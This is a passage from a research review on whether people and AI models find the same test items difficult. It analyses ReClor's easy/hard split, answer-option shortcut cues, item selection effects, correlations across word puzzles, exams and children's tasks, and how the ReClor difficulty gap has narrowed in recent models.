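The averages match the published ones: 57.1% and 67.2% for the students, and 75.5% and 40.0% for RoBERTa-large. Yet the three groups of items have the same order of difficulty for the students and the model. Only the sizes of the gaps between groups differ. RoBERTa-large scores far higher on the easiest group than on the other two, while the students score far lower on the hardest group than on the other two.

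The real items probably don't look like this, and there is no particular reason they should. But the published averages don't rule out this pattern, or many less tidy ones in between.

### An extra route to some answers

In the next example, people and a model do rank items differently, but only because the model uses a cue. The test has three biased items and three debiased items, each with four options. In each subset, the model can work out the answer to one item 60% of the time, to another 40%, and to the last 20%. When it can't, it guesses on the debiased items and is right 25% of the time, while on the biased items it uses a cue that is right 75% of the time.

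| Item | People | Model without the cue | Model with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased 1 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Biased 2 | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| Biased 3 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| **Biased average** | **70%** | **55%** | **85%** |
| Debiased 1 | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Debiased 2 | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| Debiased 3 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| **Debiased average** | **70%** | **55%** | **55%** |

The model's score drops 30 points from the biased subset to the debiased one and people's scores don't drop at all, yet within each subset the items have the same order of difficulty for both. If we mix the subsets, the orders differ. The model does better on biased item 3 than on debiased item 1, while people find biased item 3 much harder. So if "difficult" means "often failed", different items are difficult for people and the model. But the model is no better at the reasoning in biased item 3, and the disagreement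 disappears when the cue is removed.

Subset averages alone can't show whether people and models find different things difficult. The same kind of gap can appear when the items have the same order of difficulty for both, when a cue makes some items relatively easier for the model, and when their strengths really differ.

The ReClor results fit well with the idea that cues give models an extra route to the answer, since most of RoBERTa-large's drop also appeared when it saw only the answer options. The six-item example works in much the same way, because reading helps equally in both subsets and the cue helps in only one. The students had less chance to learn the cues, because only the models had trained on thousands of ReClor questions.

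*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures how much of the information in a dataset a particular family of models, V, can use, and calls the dataset difficult for V when that amount is small. For example, encrypted film reviews still contain the same information about whether each writer liked the film, but a model that can't decrypt them can't use it.

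For a single item with input x and right answer y, the measure is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′\[x\](y) − log₂ g\[∅\](y)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) is the base-2 log of the probability that a model trained on the inputs gives to the right answer, minus the base-2 log of the probability from a model of the same family trained with blank inputs. With three equally common labels, the blank-input model gives each a probability of about one third. If the other model gives the right label 90%, the item has about 1.4 bits of usable information. If it gives the right label 10%, the PVI is about −1.7 bits, because the right label was more probable without the input. A dataset's usable information is the average PVI of its items.

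On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found about 1.2 bits of usable information per pair for BERT when it had both sentences, nearly 0.6 when it had only the second, and almost none when it had only the first. Nearly half of the usable information was therefore available without the first sentence, even though the task is to judge the second sentence against the first.

As with any partial-input result, this shows that the extra route was there, not that BERT owed half of its success to it.

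Item response theory can't make this kind of comparison alone, because it uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers. Usable information can show which part of the input helps a particular model. PVI, its per-example version, also agreed with human judgments of difficulty on SNLI, so people and models can rank a test's items similarly by difficulty even when the test contains many shortcuts.

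Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, define difficulty by what a question demands rather than by who fails it. They rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and separately rate how hard it is to guess. A ReClor question with a giveaway option would keep its rating for logical reasoning but be easier to guess. The ratings don't depend on a particular group of test-takers, but they can be wrong if the rubrics misjudge what a question demands.

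The most direct test of the extra route would be to keep the EASY questions but rewrite their options so that length and wording no longer favor the right one, then give both versions to people and models. If the extra route explains the gap, the models' scores on EASY should fall close to their scores on HARD, while people's scores should stay about the same. Adding such cues to the HARD options should raise only the models' scores.

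### Selection and noise

The strongest argument that selection explains the gap is that ReClor's sorting can't filter out lucky guesses that a model repeats on every run. A similar model will tend to make the same lucky guesses on EASY and the same unlucky ones on HARD. People's scores won't differ between the two subsets, because the model's luck is unrelated to their answers. This would produce a gap like ReClor's even if models used no shortcuts and found the same questions difficult as people do.

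Luck could account for a fair number of the EASY items. The options-only models got about 43% of the test right. If they used real cues to answer 24% of the questions correctly and guessed on the other 76%, they would score 24 + 0.25 × 76 = 43%. On this rough estimate, 19 of every 43 right answers were lucky guesses.

But luck can't be the whole explanation, since the options-only models scored far above chance. Their lucky guesses also shouldn't predict how an unrelated model does, yet fastText, which had no part in the sorting, did worse on HARD too. To measure the share due to luck, researchers could train a different kind of options-only model on a different set of logic questions and see how many EASY items it gets right.

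If the filtering model has really learned to do the items it removes, as may happen with AFLite, people will also score lower on the remaining items, unless their strengths are unrelated to the model's. If they are unrelated, people and models do find different things difficult, and selection only makes that existing difference easier to see. On SNLI, people lost 0.75 in log-odds and RoBERTa-large lost 2.01, which suggests that their strengths partly overlap, although Le Bras and colleagues calculated the human scores from old labels rather than a new test.

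Researchers could reverse the selection by removing the items that one group of people answers correctly, then give the rest to new people and to models. If the choice of items drives the gap, people's accuracy should now fall more than the models'.

Finding errors in the answer key requires a separate check by experts who haven't seen the official answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the ten items that were hardest for BERT in CoLA, a test of recognizing whether sentences are grammatical, and judged some to be mislabeled. One was "Cynthia chewed", which is labeled ungrammatical in the official key.

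### Really different rankings

Difficulty also varies from one model to another. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested how well image classifiers could tell pairs of categories apart. One model was almost perfect at separating flowers from aquatic mammals but did much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates. The ranking of the pairs by difficulty changed from model to model, and a measure of how far apart the categories were in the raw images explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. If difficulty depends this much on the model, people's rankings are unlikely to match any model's exactly.

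However, every two models that Bell and Sagun compared gave positively correlated difficulty rankings. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the images themselves, and that part may well affect people too.

Studies of quiz questions also find differences between people and AI systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) sorted a set of deliberately tricky questions by accuracy. AI did better by more than 20 points on 45% of them, and people did better by that margin on 11%. Another 18% were hard for both, and 26% were about equal. But these categories don't prove that the order of difficulty differs between people and AI. If people score 90% on one question and 30% on another, and AI scores 60% and 55%, each leads by more than 20 points on one question, but the first question is easier for both.

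*Do great minds think alike?* (2024) gives each question a separate difficulty on each of five dimensions, instead of the single difficulty in the Rasch model, and weights each dimension by its relevance to the question. This approach can represent a person who is better than a model at one kind of question and worse at another. AI systems, including GPT-4 Turbo, struggled with some groups of questions on which people did much better, while GPT-4o beat individual human players on moderately difficult science questions. All of these systems are now well behind the best models.

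To show that people and models rank questions differently by difficulty, researchers need many answers to each question from both groups. They also need to find pairs in which people find one question harder and models find the other harder, and to find the same reversals with new test-takers. The questions should be free of known shortcuts and should not have been chosen based on either group's results.

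The chemistry test comes fairly close to this standard. The questions come from an ordinary school test, and the reversal on questions 15 and 16 is far too big to be noise. But Zeinfeld and colleagues didn't test how well the chatbots could answer when given only the answer options, and they acknowledge that the questions may have been in some chatbots' training data. They also pooled results from weak older chatbots and strong newer ones, so the combined ranking may not describe any single model.

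The ReClor human baseline can't be used to test whether people and models find different questions difficult. Each of its 100 questions was given to only one student, which is enough to estimate a rough average for the whole set but not to rank the questions by difficulty.

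## Do people and models fail on the same items?

In question-by-question comparisons, the questions that people fail more often are usually harder for models too, but the difficulty rankings for people and models are far from identical.

Unlike the ReClor baseline, these studies have several people's answers to each question. Most compare the errors that people and models make. Some compare effort, using the time people take and the amount of text a model writes before it answers. A few test whether models can judge what is difficult for people, or whether people can judge what is difficult for models.

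### Comparing two rankings

In the New York Times word game Spelling Bee, players get seven letters and try to list every word they can make from them. Each word must have at least four letters and include one particular letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares the results of 10,000 players per puzzle with those of seven language models in 39 configurations.

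| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it | Difficulty rank, people | Difficulty rank, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acai | 84.2% | 97.4% | 1 | 2 |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% | 2 | 1 |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% | 3 | 3 |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% | 4 | 4 |
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here d is 1 for two words and 0 for the other three, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. (Some of the studies below use Pearson's correlation, r, which has the same range but works with the actual values instead of ranks.)

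The correlation is high even though people found nearly all of these words and the models hardly any, because it compares only how the words rank in difficulty. The rankings may match so closely because Tuck and Verma listed these words as examples of a large gap between people and models. To make such a list, a word that models miss slightly less often may also need to be slightly easier for people.

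A correlation is easier to picture as a share of pairs. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, people and models agree on which of two random items is harder with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This is 50% for a correlation of 0, 63% for 0.4 and 86% for 0.9.

### Word puzzles

Across all 2,710 answers in 58 Spelling Bee puzzles, the rank correlation between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 for one of the open Qwen models to 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. People and a model therefore agreed on which of two words was harder about 59% to 64% of the time.

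With 10,000 players per puzzle, the human figures are very precise, although some players may have used the game's optional hints. The models' figures are rougher. GPT-5-mini had one attempt at each puzzle in its best setting, so each word was either found or missed, and two outcomes can't reproduce a fine ranking. If a model finds a share q of the words, its highest possible rank correlation with the human figures is about √(3q(1 − q)). GPT-5-mini found 68%, so its limit was 0.81, and its actual correlation was 0.41.

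Part of the mismatch comes from word length. The players' success rate was only 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words of seven or more letters, while the models' ratios ranged from 1.5 to over 71. Tuck and Verma suspect that models also miss words like "data" and "papa" because the letter patterns are unusual, but they didn't test this.

Dutch word puzzles show more overlap. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses puzzles that each give three clues to the same word. For example, the clues to "advocaat" are a football coach with that surname, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession (lawyer). Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles and got 54% right overall. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three solved them.

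| | Nobody solved it | One did | Two did | All three did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 43 | 47 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often on the puzzles that people also failed. It failed 27.5% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, compared with 4.7% of those that all three solved. The puzzles that no person solved were a fifth of the total but accounted for slightly more than half of the model's mistakes.

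One likely reason for the overlap is that common words are easier to retrieve. The answer's frequency in Dutch newspapers correlated with success, at 0.34 for people and 0.45 for the models.

Neither game offers answer options, so a model can't pick up cues from their length or wording. Van Noord and Voors also tested partial inputs by removing clues. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.3% of the puzzles when given one clue and 63.2% when given two, so one clue is rarely enough to find the answer.

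Models may still have an extra way to find the answer, because the clues are based on Dutch Wikipedia. A simple search program that matched the clues against Wikipedia descriptions of 2,087 candidate words chose the right word 69% of the time. Unlike most people, a model that has learned much of Wikipedia could do something similar.

### Exam questions and children's tasks

On exams, models solve many of the questions students find hardest and rarely fail the ones students find easy. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students, estimated each question's difficulty based on which models got it wrong, and compared these estimates with difficulty data from real test-takers.

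| Exam | Questions | Correlation with difficulty for students | Questions that about 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT math | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% |

The low correlation on the medical exam doesn't necessarily mean that the models struggled with different questions than the students did. Nearly every model solved the same three quarters of the questions, so those questions differ little in how hard they were for the models. Even among the third of the questions that were hardest for students, 70.4% were solved by about 90% or more of the models.

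Models rarely failed questions that students found easy. Of the easiest third for students, most models failed none on the medical exam and at most 1.3% on any of the others. In the Spelling Bee, however, nearly all the models missed words that nine out of ten players found.

On children's tasks, mismatches occur in both directions. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that can process images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered vocabulary, sentence understanding, math, visual patterns, mentally rotating shapes, and working out what other people believe or feel.

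Within each task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. Children were relatively better than models at addition and relatively worse at fractions. Counting objects in a picture was the hardest kind of math problem for the models. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate, but harder for models.

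We can learn very little from some of these small correlations. All the models were close to chance on mental rotation, so most of the variation between items is probably noise. On math, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every item in the comparison correctly, so Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation.

Two test-takers can also fail the same item in different ways, so Tan and colleagues compared which wrong answers they chose. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

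D = Σₐ c(a) × ln( c(a) / m(a) )

where c(a) is the share of children who chose option a and m(a) is how often the model chose it. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same. In math, sentence understanding and the task about other people's beliefs, small models came closest to the answers of less able children and large models to those of more able ones.

This measure heavily penalizes a model for never choosing an option that some children choose. If 10% of children pick an option and the model never does, that option alone adds about 2.5 to D, because Tan and colleagues used a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. They ran each model at least ten times per item. A model with a 10% chance of picking the option on each run would still have about a one-in-three chance of never picking it in ten runs.

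### Stories, sentence pairs and photographs

People and models overlap most in their errors on a test in which both choose the better explanation for a short story. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they" later have to make something seem like part of the act. The right explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

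Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 such items to eight models and 120 people, with about 30 people answering each item. After controlling for item length, people's accuracy on an item correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that got it right. People scored 84.6% on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% on items that at least three quarters got wrong.

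These items had already gone through adversarial filtering, in which the dataset's creators used BERT to select pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart. Arthur also kept only items whose two explanations differed in length by at most one word. So people and newer models can agree closely on which items are difficult even after researchers remove the ones an older model found easy.

However, 48.7% is about what guessing between two options would give. Some items that both people and models were marked wrong on may have a wrong or debatable official answer, and adversarial filtering tends to keep such items. The correlation of 0.67 may therefore overstate how much people and models find the same items truly difficult.

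For sentence pairs, the evidence is older and weaker. In 2017, Lalor and colleagues found that neural networks generally did better on SNLI pairs that were easy for people. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) instead measured difficulty for people by how much annotators disagreed about the label. They tested 29 models, most of them small versions of BERT.

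The correlation between human disagreement and the share of models that failed was 0.33 to 0.40 on SNLI and 0.12 to 0.22 on MNLI. It was also weak, at 0.12 to 0.19, on DynaSent, where the task is to label a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Mickus and colleagues also tried other measures of difficulty for models, such as how unsure they were of their answers. Some of these had near-zero or slightly negative correlations with human disagreement.

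In other words, if we compare an SNLI pair that most models got wrong with one that most got right, annotators disagreed more about the first 67% of the time for one group of models and 72% for the other.

But a model can get a disputed pair right by choosing the label that most annotators prefer, so disagreement among annotators isn't the same as failure. Low correlations are therefore weaker evidence of a difference between people and models here than on a test with undisputed answers.

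Models' errors often resemble one another more than they resemble people's. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 very different image classifiers on ImageNet photographs. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the photographs, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. Only the remaining 42.5% could show much difference between the models.

In a more controlled experiment, Meding and colleagues trained variants of one network and measured how far their errors overlapped beyond chance:

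κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two networks agree on a photograph when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 69% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 57% of photographs. The measured κ was around 0.7, so they agreed on about 87%.

When Meding and colleagues removed the photographs that nearly all networks got right or nearly all got wrong, κ fell sharply, often to near zero. They conclude that these photographs had made the networks look more alike than they are. But removing the photographs on which the networks agreed most was bound to lower κ somewhat.

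### Time and effort

Response times can reveal differences that don't show up in error rates. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers use the length of that reasoning as a rough measure of effort. They measure the length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

De Varda and colleagues compared human response times with the length of models' reasoning in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), using seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and logic problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, as Hu and Wang report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026).

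The higher figure is less relevant here. It comes from only seven points, one per task, and shows that the model wrote more on the kinds of problem that take people longer. The 0.57 is about individual problems, such as whether one sum takes longer than another.

Critics have questioned what these correlations mean. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models may write at length even about 2 + 2, and suspected that the length reflects habits from training. Others objected that the written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer, or that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. The last two objections matter less here, because people and models can find the same items difficult without solving them in the same way.

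Hu and Wang tested two open models from OpenAI on six of the tasks, each at three effort settings. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the effort setting. But the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, especially in arithmetic, so this was a weak test of whether extra effort matters.

The comparison of different kinds of sum is stronger evidence. When the numbers appeared as digits, people took longer over sums that require carrying, such as 27 + 15, than over sums that don't, but the difference was too small to be reliable when the numbers were written as words. The larger model showed the same pattern in the length of its reasoning. A general tendency to write more about longer questions wouldn't easily explain this pattern.

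Question length is a common confound in these studies because people need more time to read longer items. In Arthur's story test, length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. After removing the effect of length, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between people's response times and the token counts of seven reasoning models, and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task with no correct answers. 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson varied the difficulty by changing how similar the two posts were in offensiveness.

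When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer to decide, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens. For individual decisions, the correlation between people's decision times and the models' token counts was only 0.15 to 0.19. But when Davidson averaged the results for each combination of offensive language, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

There were 28 combinations, so each average covers nearly 1,000 decisions. Averaging removes much of the noise from things like slow or distracted readers. It also removes any real differences between pairs in the same combination, so the higher figures show that people and models slow down for the same types of decision, but not whether they slow down for the same individual pairs.

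Made-up words are an exception to the general pattern. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 60 Italian speakers and 50 items each. In one, people chose which of two made-up words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning to a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the other, they matched a made-up word to one of two real words.

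Chen and colleagues calculated eight correlations between response times and token counts, one for each combination of two reasoning models, two prompts and two experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only one was significant (p = 0.046). If there were no relationship and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one of the eight reaching p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

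Fifty items is a small number, but if the true correlation had been 0.3 every time, we would expect about four or five of the eight results to be significant. Random variation in people's choices doesn't seem to be the problem either. When Chen and colleagues split the participants into random halves, the halves' choices correlated at about 0.85 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

A more likely reason is that the models could barely distinguish the better answer from the worse one. When asked three times, o4-mini gave the same answer every time on only 16% to 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 32% to 52%. If a model can't detect what makes one option better, the length of its reasoning can hardly reflect how difficult people find the choice.

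### Predicting what others find difficult

People can predict that a question will be hard for others without finding it hard themselves. A good math teacher, for example, has no trouble with fractions but knows that many pupils do. Similarly, a model that never fails could still rank questions correctly by their difficulty for students if it had enough information about the mistakes students make.

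Models so far aren't very good at predicting which exam questions students will find difficult. Li and colleagues gave 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it would be for students. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, ahead of the newer and more capable GPT-5, at 0.34. The stronger models' predictions tended to agree more with each other than with the student data.

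The medical questions again had the worst average, 0.13. But they come from Yaneva and colleagues' shared task, where even systems built to predict difficulty barely beat a crude baseline.

Asking models to play a weak, average or strong student didn't make them behave like one, as their own accuracy on the exams usually changed by less than a percentage point. Averaging a model's predictions over these roles and the ordinary prompt helped, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to reduced noise rather than better imitation of students.

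The models weren't good at predicting their own failures either. Li and colleagues compared questions a model got wrong with questions it got right, and checked how often it had rated the one it got wrong as more difficult. The average was 56% and GPT-5 reached 67%, where chance is 50%. So the models' difficulty predictions didn't simply reflect which questions they got wrong themselves.

Averaged over the four exams, the models' actual failures and their predictions of difficulty both correlate with student difficulty at about 0.28, although Li and colleagues say the failures match "even worse". The comparison is also uneven, because the failures come from all 21 models together and the predictions from one model at a time. When Li and colleagues combined the best models' predictions on SAT math, the correlation reached 0.66, compared with 0.39 for failures.

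*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that researchers can read human difficulty labels from models' internal states, the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, although the two seem to conflict. Researchers use problems with known human difficulty to find the pattern in the internal states that corresponds to difficulty, but Li and colleagues gave their models no such examples. A model may therefore hold information related to human difficulty without using it when asked for a rating. The pattern could also reflect something simpler that often accompanies difficulty, such as the topic.

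People can predict fairly well which images neural networks find difficult, at least in extreme cases. Meding and colleagues showed people with no background in machine learning two photographs, one that nearly all image classifiers got right and one that nearly all got wrong, and asked which was easier for a neural network. They chose correctly 81.4% of the time. Photographs of middling difficulty would presumably be harder to tell apart. The result doesn't show that people would fail to recognize the objects in the photographs that classifiers got wrong.

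### How large is the overlap?

A correlation can be low because people and models really differ, or because the measurements are poor. Reliability, R, is the correlation we would expect if we repeated the same measurement with new people or new model runs. It limits the observed correlation as follows:

observed r = true r × √( R_people × R_models )

The Dutch puzzles show how much this can matter. If only a third of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is still a 30% chance that three in a row will fail it, so "nobody solved it" doesn't mean that nobody could. The number of people who solved each puzzle has a variance of 1.24. If all the puzzles were equally difficult, chance alone would produce a variance of 3 × 0.54 × 0.46 ≈ 0.75. A standard formula for k answers per item then gives

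R = k / (k − 1) × (1 − chance variance / actual variance) = 1.5 × (1 − 0.75 / 1.24) ≈ 0.6

Because these results have a reliability of about 0.6, even a model whose difficulty ordering exactly matched that of Dutch speakers in general would reach a correlation of only about √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with them. With 30 people per puzzle, the reliability would be about 0.94 and the highest expected correlation about 0.97.

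Noise on the model's side matters too. In Arthur's study, the correlation between human response times and GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning length rose from 0.41 with a single run without randomness to 0.55 with an average of 25 runs with some randomness. The human times had a reliability of 0.86, so the best model's correlation of 0.55 would be about 0.60 if the human times contained no noise.

The table compares the results for errors. The last column uses the formula for pairs, so it is approximate.

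| Study | Items | People per item | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck and Verma | Spelling Bee words | 10,000 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 59% to 64% |
| Li and colleagues | medical exam | over 300 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Li and colleagues | other exams | not stated | 0.30 to 0.39 | 60% to 63% |
| Arthur | story explanations | about 30 | 0.67 | 73% |

Noise in the human data can't explain the low figures for the Spelling Bee or the medical exam, because so many people answered each item. The models' very high scores on the medical exam could well explain its low figure, since they left few failures to rank. That explanation doesn't fit the Spelling Bee, where models missed plenty of words.

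Squaring the correlation between two rankings gives the share of variation in one that the other explains. For the Spelling Bee this is 8% to 18%, which leaves 82% to 92% unexplained. Tuck and Verma put the unexplained share at 60% to 80%, which is too low for their correlations. For the story test, the explained share is about 45%, though disputed answers may have inflated it.

The overlap therefore seems real but moderate, and it depends heavily on the task. Cues in the answer options can't explain why models miss "data" in the Spelling Bee, which has no options. So at least some of the difference between people and models must come from something other than the shortcuts the ReClor split was designed to remove.

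## Does the gap close as models get stronger?

On ReClor, the gap has nearly disappeared. The best general-purpose models now get about 96% of both the EASY and the HARD questions right. The large drop from EASY to HARD in 2020 was therefore not a fixed property of neural networks, as experiments from that time already suggested.

### Early signs

RACE, the reading test from Chinese schools, has almost 98,000 questions, about 21 times as many as ReClor's training set. Yu and colleagues trained six models on RACE and then ReClor, and compared them with the same models trained on ReClor alone.

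| Model | EASY, ReClor only → RACE first | HARD, ReClor only → RACE first |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 71.6% → 68.9% | 28.2% → 34.3% |
| BERT-large | 72.0% → 73.9% | 32.3% → 39.3% |
| XLNet-base | 75.2% → 76.1% | 30.9% → 39.3% |
| XLNet-large | 75.7% → 77.7% | 40.5% → 50.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1% → 72.5% | 30.7% → 37.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.5% → 78.9% | 40.0% → 54.3% |

Every model gained at least 6 points on HARD, and none gained more than 3.4 on EASY. The models had less room to improve on EASY, but this explains only part of the difference, because training on RACE removed 24% of RoBERTa-large's mistakes on HARD and only 14% on EASY.

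RACE probably helped because it gave the models a lot of practice at using a passage, but it may have improved their reading more than their logic. Yu and colleagues broke down XLNet-large's results by question type and found clear gains on HARD questions that ask for the main point or the best-supported statement. They suspect that these questions need less logical reasoning and resemble some RACE questions.

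The COPA experiments are easier to interpret because the test questions stayed the same and only the training data changed. Balanced COPA pairs each training item with a mirrored one, so the wording of the options no longer helps predict the answer. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* also includes a training run on half of Balanced COPA, a subset with as many items as the original training set.

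| Training data | BERT-large, Easy → Hard | RoBERTa-large, Easy → Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original COPA (500 items) | 83.9% → 71.9% | 91.6% → 85.3% |
| Half of Balanced COPA (500 items) | 76.8% → 72.8% | 87.4% → 85.4% |
| Balanced COPA (1,000 items) | 74.7% → 74.4% | 88.9% → 89.0% |

If the Easy items were easier for reasons other than their cues, the models should still have done better on them after balanced training. They didn't, so most of the gap seems to have come from cues that the models learned from the original training set. This probably applies to RoBERTa-large too, even though an older system that never trained on COPA had the same 6.3-point drop. The COPA researchers conclude that RoBERTa doesn't appear to rely on superficial cues, but the disappearance of its gap suggests that it relied on them a little. (Each score is an average of only three training runs, so differences of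 a point or two mean little.)

The two models closed the gap in different ways. BERT-large lost 9 points on Easy and gained only 2.5 on Hard, so most of the change came from losing the benefit of the cues. RoBERTa-large lost less on Easy and gained more on Hard, and its overall score rose slightly.

### ReClor scores in 2026

*KDASO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports separate EASY and HARD scores for several recent models. The paper is mainly about using language models to settle disputes between a ride-hailing company's drivers and passengers, but it also uses ReClor as a test.

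A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped using cues, because it may simply need them less often. Imagine a model that can solve a share s of the questions in each part by reading the passage. On the rest, it does as well as RoBERTa-large did with only the options, which was 69.5% on EASY and 22.5% on HARD. Its scores would be

EASY = s + (1 − s) × 69.5%

HARD = s + (1 − s) × 22.5%

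and the gap would be (1 − s) × 47 points. A model that solved 20% of the questions would have a gap of about 38 points, and one that solved 95% would have a gap of about 2, although both used the same cues whenever they got stuck.

The HARD score determines s, so we can calculate each model's expected gap and compare it with the actual one. The table starts with RoBERTa-large's scores from 2020. The next four models, from 2022 to 2024, were built specially for logical reasoning. The last five are general-purpose language models.

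| Model | EASY | HARD | Gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 75.5% | 40.0% | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, RACE first | 78.9% | 54.3% | 24.6 | 27.7 |
| LReasoner | 87.0% | 67.5% | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| MERIt | 85.2% | 74.6% | 10.6 | 15.4 |
| IDOL | 87.7% | 75.0% | 12.7 | 15.2 |
| AMR-LDA | 91.6% | 89.1% | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.9% | 86.8% | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 90.3% | −0.8 | 5.9 |
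| QwQ-32B | 94.1% | 90.7% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% | 95.9% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 96.9% | −0.8 | 1.9 |

LReasoner's actual gap is almost the same as its expected gap. Its gap is 16 points smaller than RoBERTa-large's, but it may have used the cues just as much on the questions it couldn't solve.

That explanation doesn't work for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. They still get about a tenth or more of the HARD questions wrong, so cues could noticeably raise their EASY scores, yet they have almost no gap. The difference between their actual and expected gaps is about four standard errors, too large to be due to chance. A ceiling effect doesn't explain it either, since IDOL has nearly the same EASY score as Qwen3-8B but scores 12 points lower on HARD.

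The most likely explanation is that general-purpose models are usually given such tests without fine-tuning, so they had less chance to learn ReClor's cues. But AMR-LDA's results suggest that training on ReClor doesn't have to produce a large gap.

We can learn little from the gaps of the two strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro made about 17 mistakes on each part, and even if it fully used the cues RoBERTa-large uses, its gap would be only 2 points.

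All of the recent scores come from one paper, which is a reason for some caution. Weighting them by 440 EASY and 560 HARD questions reproduces the overall scores, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues used the original split. But they also report a surprisingly high 90.8% on HARD for NeoBERT, a much smaller model of BERT's general type. Separate EASY and HARD scores from another team would help check these results.

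If the scores are right, Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 30 points higher than the ten graduate students on HARD. It also scored higher than the 91.5% that crowd workers reached by majority vote, although they answered different ReClor questions.

### Had the models seen the questions before?

Yu and colleagues collected ReClor from public websites and books, and 91% of the questions come from real exams. A language model trained on much of the web may well have seen many of these questions and their answers. Yu and colleagues shuffled the options, but a model could still recognize the right one.

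Memorization could close the gap without any improvement in reasoning. A model that has memorized the answers doesn't need cues, so it can do equally well on EASY and HARD.

One way to check for this is to use questions too new to be in the training data. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT. All eight had training cutoffs before that date, according to their developers. Fifty questions test logical reasoning, like those in ReClor, and 27 test reading comprehension. Each has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%. Ku also gave the models 1,037 older LSAT questions that could have been in their training data.

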